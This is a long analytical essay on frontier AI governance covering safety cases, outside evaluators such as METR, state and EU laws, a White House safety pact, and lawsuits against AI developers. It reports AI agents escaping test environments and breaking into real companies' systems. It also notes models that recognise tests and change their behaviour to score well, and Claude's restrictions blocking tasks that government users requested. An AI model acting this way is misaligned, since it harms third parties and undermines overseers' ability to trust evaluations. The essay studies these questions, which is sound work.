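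For years before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers recorded the damage, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. The launch had already been delayed several times, and by then anyone who wanted to stop it had to prove that it was unsafe. NASA's managers sincerely believed that the shuttle would be fine, and they overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

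The operators of Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, habitually dealt with small faults without reporting or analysing them. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open, contradictory instrument readings misled the operators about what was happening inside the reactor, and part of it melted. The information they needed existed but hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software had begun as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and assessed each change as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

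Barkett and colleagues find four causes common to the three disasters: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, information that departments don't share, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. They think all four are present at frontier developers today. They also conclude that a company could complete every safety process correctly and still cause a catastrophe, because people in the three disasters mostly followed procedure.

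Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters, however, and almost any disaster has warning signs in hindsight. Many organisations with tight schedules and friendly regulators never have a serious accident. They acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure, and that the evidence from AI companies also fits organisations learning under difficult conditions.

One suggested way to tell learning from drift is to look at what prompts a company to change its safety policy. Changes that follow new discoveries about safety suggest learning, while changes that respond to competition and make the policy more permissive suggest drift. By this test, the changes to the pledges to pause look more like drift, because they tie safeguards to what competitors do.

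But Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge doesn't fit Vaughan's account well. NASA's managers thought the launch was safe. Anthropic made a deliberate trade-off, which people can do without believing the danger is small. Anthropic also raised its risk rating in August, whereas people who have got used to a danger tend to play it down.

Developers have also reacted to alarming events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra notes that after this and several other incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. It would be more worrying if no developer slowed down after a later incident of the same size.

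### Can a safety case settle it?

Safety cases are supposed to guard against this kind of complacency by making developers spell out their reasoning. British nuclear operators have used them since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares that tradition with AI researchers' proposals and finds that the AI versions leave out much of what made safety cases useful.

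Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. Engineers start a safety case when design begins and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI developers usually start one when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design. Test flights are only one check on those choices, so completing them without a crash isn't enough for certification.

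Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of the arguments work. In one proposed template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why they support such a broad claim. At worst, a safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

Anthropic's August report partly answers this criticism. In it, Anthropic examines whether the particular training its models received could have made them misaligned, and concludes that this is "somewhat unlikely". That conclusion is weak by aviation standards, but it might be the strongest one Anthropic could honestly reach. Nobody can yet explain why a given course of training produces an honest model in the way an engineer can explain why a wing holds under load, so even a developer that began its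 safety case on the first day would have to rely heavily on testing the finished product.

Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this is no longer true, because companies make these decisions under time pressure and an AI system can write a coherent safety document that no person fully understands. They propose that the person who approves a release should set out what they do and don't understand, and that others should test them on it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate about a thesis. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they haven't yet tested a real decision-maker.

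An outsider can't infer much from the quality of a long, well-argued safety document, because a careless company could now produce one too.

### When a signal separates safe from unsafe

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, a degree can help an employer identify able workers even if they learned nothing useful, because studying is easier for them. The degree works as a signal only because less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting. Similarly, a safety practice can distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones only if unsafe developers would find it too hard to be worth adopting.

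Suppose that approval is worth 100 to a developer and that publishing a safety framework costs 5. A safe developer publishes and gains 95. An unsafe developer can write the same document for the same 5, so it publishes too. If half of all developers are safe, a customer who sees a framework should still put the chance that its developer is safe at 50 per cent.

Now suppose that outsiders sometimes expose an unsafe developer. It loses the 100, and lawsuits, resignations and stricter rules cost it a further 200. If the chance of exposure is *p*, its expected gain from publishing is

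(1 − p) × 100 − p × 200 − 5 = 95 − 300p

A developer that doesn't publish gets no approval and risks no loss, so its gain is zero. The unsafe developer therefore stops publishing when *p* rises above 95/300, or about 0.32.

| Chance of exposure | Unsafe developer's expected gain from publishing | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | Both |
| 10% | 65 | Both |
| 20% | 35 | Both |
| 32% | −1 | Only safe developers |
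| 50% | −55 | Only safe developers |

Below the threshold, scrutiny helps little. If 50 of 100 developers are safe and each unsafe one has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, all 100 publish and outsiders expose 10 of the unsafe ones. Of the 90 that still look good, 50 are safe, so a customer who knows that a developer has come through this scrutiny can raise the probability that it is safe only from 50 per cent to 56. Above the threshold, unsafe developers don't publish, so a published framework is excellent evidence that a developer is safe.

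The chance of exposure needed to deter an unsafe developer from publishing depends on the penalty. If the further penalty for exposure were only 50, the developer would keep publishing until the chance of exposure passed 63 per cent. If it were 850, a 10 per cent chance would be enough to deter it. Evaluators also have to avoid falsely accusing safe developers. A safe developer would still publish if the chance of a false accusation were 10 per cent, but not if it were 40 per cent.

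These numbers are invented, and real companies are neither simply safe nor simply unsafe. But the model helps in assessing an argument that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in October 2026. When a critic asked how Anthropic's conduct fitted its talk about safety, Amodei listed things the company had done at a commercial cost, such as filtering strictly for biological weapons, delaying Mythos and backing California's safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several of these cases.

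A safety practice helps outsiders tell a safe developer from an unsafe one when it costs the unsafe one more. High cost alone isn't enough. If a practice costs every developer 60 and wins approval worth 100, an unsafe developer that doesn't expect exposure will adopt it too, and be 40 better off. Strict filters probably annoy customers about equally at both kinds of developer, so they are a weak signal, although they may prevent an attack whatever the developer's motive for using them. Letting a critical outsider investigate and publish the findings is a better signal, because it hurts a developer with a lot to hide much more than one with little.

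The model's least realistic assumption is that an unsafe developer knows it is unsafe. NASA's managers would willingly have published a safety framework the day before the *Challenger* launch, because they didn't expect an investigator to find anything. The threat of exposure can't deter a company that believes it is safe, but an outside check could still help by finding the problem in time to fix it.

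### What makes exposure more likely?

Outsiders learn that a developer is unsafe only if somebody sees the evidence, recognises what it means, and tells the public convincingly. Suppose an evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the evidence, a 70 per cent chance of recognising it, and a 50 per cent chance of being free to publish it. The chance of exposure is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent, which isn't enough to deter the unsafe developer in the example. If the chance of publication rose to 80 per cent, the chance of exposure would be about 45 per cent, which is more than enough.

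An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the last of these steps matters. The state required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

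- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, when the true levels were often above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

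This is unusually good evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the different rules. It shows that independent auditing can change what companies do as well as what they report. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the same plants got all of them.

The experiment also dealt with an easier problem than AI safety. An engineer with the right equipment could climb a chimney and find out whether an auditor had lied. The factories knew how to cut pollution, and the regulator could punish factories that didn't cut it. The instruments in Gujarat worked, but the auditors were dishonest. METR's complaint about Anthropic's risk report was that the methods might not detect the danger even when used honestly, a problem that changing who pays the auditor wouldn't fix.

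### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

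Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets METR see this material and report its conclusions. METR publishes the results itself, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them. This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

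Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether any findings depend on what was removed. This rule soon proved useful for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

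That may well be a good reason, since helping competitors speed up could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's judgment much more than they did after its previous large exercise, which assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. Closer access involves more secrets, so it may often help evaluators learn more while leaving the public less able to check their conclusions.

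The best evidence that outside access makes exposure more likely is an incident that Anthropic's own staff found while preparing to share material with METR. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records. Staff came across them in August while collecting the material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

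Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for seven months, and the company found it partly because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the missing records anyway. But it shows that preparing to give an evaluator access can help a company discover problems before the evaluator has read anything.

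### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has only some of what worked in Gujarat. Anthropic chose METR, whereas auditors in the experiment were assigned at random. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has money from elsewhere, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The companies it studies have also provided it with access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use.

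METR probably needs access to Anthropic's models more than it needs the company's money. An organisation that exists to study the most capable models can't do much if their developers stop giving it access. An evaluator in that position might soften a criticism to protect the relationship, just as an auditor in Gujarat might have done to keep a client.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. In the Boeing case, decades of friendly cooperation had led the regulator to trust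 the company when it should have checked.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that it has become a rubber stamp. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argued that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also called the misalignment argument "far from adequate".

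However, METR agreed with Anthropic in both October and November that the overall risk was low. We would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if METR were a friendly evaluator that criticises the methods and accepts the verdict. Outsiders could distinguish these two possibilities more easily if METR had ever told a developer that its risk was high.

Gyges is right that METR has little power over Anthropic. It can't stop a release, and it has access because Anthropic allows it. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't need a developer's cooperation to get access and aren't funded by the companies they evaluate. Their model is the American board that investigates air crashes, which is independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. Only a government could give an AI evaluator comparable rights. In the meantime, a developer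 that ended METR's access after a critical report would attract a lot of attention, so the arrangement is harder to cancel than its terms suggest.

### Gaming the evaluators

Companies can learn to satisfy an evaluator as they do any other audience. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Factories in Gujarat passed audits for years while breaking the law. A bad audit, like the unused pay plans, can do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have asked questions.

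Frontier developers can also appear safer than they are in other ways. A developer that knows an evaluator's tests can train its models on similar ones, and the scores will rise whether or not the models become safer. It could do this without intending to cheat, since engineers normally work by improving results on known tests. A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour to score well without anyone at the company knowing.

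Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She adds that competitors could copy safety methods that work, and that people with no stake in the industry could help set standards. The redactions in November show how far a company's interests can limit publication, even when the evaluator wants to be open.

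Openness also conflicts with the need for tests that developers can't prepare for. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it had used. Publishing every test makes an evaluator's work easy to repeat, but also makes it easy for developers to train models to pass them. If the evaluator publishes none, outsiders have to trust its results.

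Schools handle this conflict by keeping exam questions secret until students have taken the exam, then publishing them and writing new ones. Evaluators could do the same, and a second organisation could repeat a random sample of the first one's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so it could easily find a second organisation. But new tests take time to write, and models have been outgrowing the old ones faster than evaluators can replace them.

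## What do governments reward and punish?

Unlike METR, governments can demand documents that a developer would rather keep private, impose fines, or stop a company from selling a model. These powers make them the audience best placed to reward safety itself rather than the appearance of it. But officials are short of time and expertise too, and research on other areas of law suggests that they often settle for checking whether a company has the right policies and departments.

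### How courts came to trust company procedures

The best-known version of this argument comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley who studied American discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but said little about how to comply. Employers worried about lawsuits, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up internal complaints procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as what the law required, and eventually a large employer without a complaints procedure looked negligent.

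When employees sued for discrimination, judges could see an employer's written policy more easily than its motives. A judge could mention the policy in passing, treat it as relevant evidence, or defer to it. Deferring meant inferring from the policy's existence that the employer had treated people fairly, without asking whether the policy worked. Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) and found that deference became more common over time and was most likely when the person suing had little clout.

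In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. In practice, an anti-harassment policy and a complaints procedure became the usual way to show reasonable care.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's content comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Meyer and Rowan had explained why a company adopts a structure that society expects, and Edelman went further by explaining how that structure can become the official test of whether the company obeyed the law.

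The study doesn't show that judges decided any particular case wrongly. Complaints procedures may have improved between 1965 and 1999, in which case judges were right to give them more weight. But a judge could check a complaints procedure by asking how many complaints it had upheld, while nobody can count the catastrophes a safety framework has prevented. If Edelman was right about employment, officials would probably be even more tempted to defer to AI companies than judges were to defer to employers.

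### Three laws about frameworks

Frontier AI companies created their structures before the law addressed them. Legislators wrote the safety framework into statute within about two years of Anthropic publishing the first one, faster than judges accepted employers' procedures, which they did case by case over several decades.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that the stricter American state bills failed and that those that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. The governor vetoed it in 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has neither requirement.

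A regulator could check whether a framework exists, whether the developer follows it (adherence), and whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low (adequacy). Checking adherence can expose a policy–practice gap, but only checking adequacy can expose a means–ends gap.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
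| Adherence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy | No | No | Partly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary to sign; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026 |

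SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't specify how low that risk has to be.

California law gives developers a legal reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. A developer that falls short of a strict promise in its framework has broken the law, so a sensible lawyer would advise it to write a weaker one next time.

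SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The formal theory predicts that audiences will punish a developer for openly abandoning a code it used to keep, but California's legislators chose to allow this if the developer explains why.

New York came closer to checking adequacy. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law is still stricter than California's in some ways, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. But CSIS notes that it doesn't protect whistleblowers, who are often the only people who can reveal that a company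 has ignored its framework.

New York and California also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their AI bills. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included it, but that it faced fierce opposition and was gone by the time the governor signed. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, but Illinois recently approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

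The EU goes furthest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice is one recognised way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Officials can ask questions, test the model themselves, and ultimately restrict it or take it off the market. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so officials start from the company's view of what is safe enough.

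A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or about 26 minutes of revenue. For a company of that size, the embarrassment of a court case would probably matter more than the Californian fine.

None of the three regimes seems to have produced a fine so far. New York's isn't yet in force, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. In California, a watchdog rather than a prosecutor started the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A class action over the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face relies mainly on a computer-crime statute. But according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it also draws on California's SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't avoid liability by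 claiming that the agents acted on their own.

Edelman's account explains how these laws came about better than it explains their content. Lawmakers adopted a structure that companies had designed, but they also made it an offence for a company to ignore its own framework, which is more than deferential judges required of employers. The main test of Edelman's account will come when a model causes serious harm even though its developer followed its framework. If a court treats the framework as proof that the developer was careful, the account will hold for AI too.

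### A pact with the president

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

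1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
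4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The agreement creates no legal duties, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

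Banks have organised their controls in much this way for years. The pact calls for more than many developers had promised before, including internal audits, which most of the frameworks graded by SaferAI lacked. Its third layer also includes checking whether the controls work, which SB 53 does not require. On paper, this makes the pact stronger than the statute in one important respect, but a company can ignore the pact without breaking the law.

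*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the pact in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but argues that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that for outside evaluation to change anything, it needs agreed standards of measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". The pact commits companies to fixing faults, but leaves each company's own board to make sure it happens.

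Signing the pact may have given the companies some protection from regulation. Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. She also reports that the Speaker of the House thinks technical progress has made Congress's earlier ideas obsolete. Similarly, the companies that adopted executive pay plans but never used them then faced less pressure for serious reform. But Trump opposed new rules before anyone signed the pact, so a law might not have passed even without it.

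It is also hard to know how much of the companies' welcome at the White House had to do with safety. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The president also wants American companies to build data centres quickly, and a developer could please him with both donations and construction without making any model safer.

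### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

Four days before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the pact, the company lost a court case against the same administration over limits on what customers could do with Claude.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted the company to relax them. After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing, according to another Reuters report, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

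Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

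Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority on the Washington court found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting more regulation. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation then under way. The majority held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

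Anthropic said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a heavily restricted model might stop working in the middle of an operation, and the court's majority took this fear seriously. Someone could reasonably hold both of these views about reliability. But the Pentagon was enforcing a rule about authority, that a supplier must not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought. Anthropic's safety practice violated that rule, so its safety record could not help it comply.

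Anthropic also kept to these limits in practice, and the Pentagon objected because it did. If the company had put them in the contract for show and let Claude do whatever military users asked, the Pentagon would have had less reason to object.

This was one customer with unusual needs, and the limits cover only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm. Other audiences saw the refusal very differently, including customers who admired it. The case shows that a safety practice can lose a developer official favour, but Anthropic remained at the frontier, and its other sources of income kept the loss from threatening its survival.

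### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026, another part of the government acted against Anthropic for a different reason. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day.

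Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it introduced the model in April, but this did not reassure the White House. According to CSIS, news of what Mythos could do led officials to consider, for the first time under Trump, reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe".

An export control is an odd way to enforce safety in that sense, because a model that might deceive its users or escape from a test environment is just as dangerous in one country as in another. A rule based on citizenship makes more sense if officials are worried about who gets hold of a powerful capability. The directive therefore seems to have reflected an expectation that developers keep strategically important technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic could have followed its framework fully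 and still failed to meet that expectation.

The episode also counts against a simple reading of Edelman. Officials reacted to the model's abilities rather than settling for the existence of the right documents, and they accepted harm to a leading American company. But responding to capability is different from responding to safety. Two developers with equally capable models might have received the same directive even if one guarded its model well and the other badly. The review that ended the restrictions may have looked at safeguards, but outsiders have little basis for judging how thoroughly.

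These reviews may stay secret. In June, Trump also signed an executive order telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for government access to new models. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers would provide access for up to thirty days before release, and criticises the process as secretive. CSIS describes it as voluntary. A private review could still uncover dangers that a published framework hides. But if the public learns only that a model has been reviewed, people will have to rely on the government's approval much as they now rely on the company's.

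### When safety claims become evidence

The day after the White House signing, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer, so it wasn't a response to the pact. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) says a spokesperson declined to comment further. It isn't publicly known which products or statements the agency is examining, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

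The FTC can act against AI companies without a law specific to AI. It can act against a company for deception if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. To act against an unfair practice, it has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

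When a danger hasn't yet caused harm, a deception case could be easier to bring than other cases because it doesn't depend on an injury. Brinsa (2026), in the consultant's commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, gives the example of a salesperson who tells a business that the AI agents run in a contained environment. If the environment isn't contained, the salesperson might have made a false claim about a product. Model reports and incident records could then help investigators compare what the company told customers with what it knew.

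Brinsa also reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR. This could make outside evaluation more powerful, because a regulator might use its legal powers to act on an evaluator's findings. It could also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access, since anything the evaluators write down might be used in court.

State prosecutors have gone further. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight others sued it under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, which suggests that some in the president's party don't share his trust in self-policing.

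Most of the allegations concern harm to individual users. The states accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT give dangerous medical advice, encourage delusions and coach people towards suicide or violence. But they also mention agents that hacked into other companies. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing while undermining safety for profit, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026). Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

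OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident at Hugging Face. All the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

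The standard in these cases is much closer to the one safety researchers care about. The attorneys general are in effect asking whether OpenAI's assurances were true and whether its tests were adequate. A company that ran every test it had promised could still lose if it led customers to believe that the tests were good enough when they weren't. California and New York left the question of adequacy out of their AI laws, but the attorneys general are raising it under much older statutes.

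The possible penalties are also larger. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Meta's settlement covered a vast number of alleged harms across those states, so OpenAI's eight cases may be worth far less. Even so, a careless developer that might disregard a $1 million fine would have to take a settlement of that kind seriously.

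Liability for statements can lead a company to do more testing so that its claims are true, but it might also lead the company to make fewer claims. A 186-page risk report gives a prosecutor much more to search for errors than a vague paragraph does. Laws that require publication help by making silence illegal, though they can't easily stop a company from filling its report with cautious generalities. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith, which should make honest developers less afraid to be candid.

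Such lawsuits also tend to come late. The states sued after families had reported suicides and after agents had broken into real companies. Punishment after the fact gives other developers a reason to be careful, but it works badly for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

### Do developers want to be regulated?

Frontier developers ask governments to regulate them unusually often. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 the company backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers.

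Amodei made the most detailed proposals in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

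In 1971 the economist George Stigler famously argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They usually do this by raising costs for newcomers. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million loses 10 per cent. The large company might willingly pay $20 million a year to drive out the start-up. It would also gain legitimacy, because asking for the rules would make it look responsible.

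Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion. Developers have had a good deal of influence over what becomes law. Anthropic wrote its own model transparency rules for legislators in 2025, and CSIS found them among the lightest of the nine sets it compared. They were the only set without measures to protect models from theft. A law based on what the leading companies already do costs them very little.

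But the laws that have passed don't look much like barriers to entry. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, so the $200 million start-up in the example would escape most of the cost. Developers' influence seems to have weakened the rules for everyone rather than made them harder for newcomers. That is closer to Edelman's account than to Stigler's, because the companies did more to define compliance than to shut others out.

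Amodei's proposals are also harder to explain as self-interest than a disclosure law would be. A government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic. The proposed wait would most hurt whichever company was about to use the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic, and would give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic has also spent much of 2026 in dispute with the administration that would be using these new powers, so it can't count on friendly treatment.

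A cynic could answer that Amodei risks little by proposing a rule that has little chance of becoming law. Trump opposes new legislation, so Amodei can win approval from worried staff and voters now and may never have to comply. The wait might also suit a company that wants to slow down but fears that its competitors won't, in which case it would serve both the company's own interests and safety.

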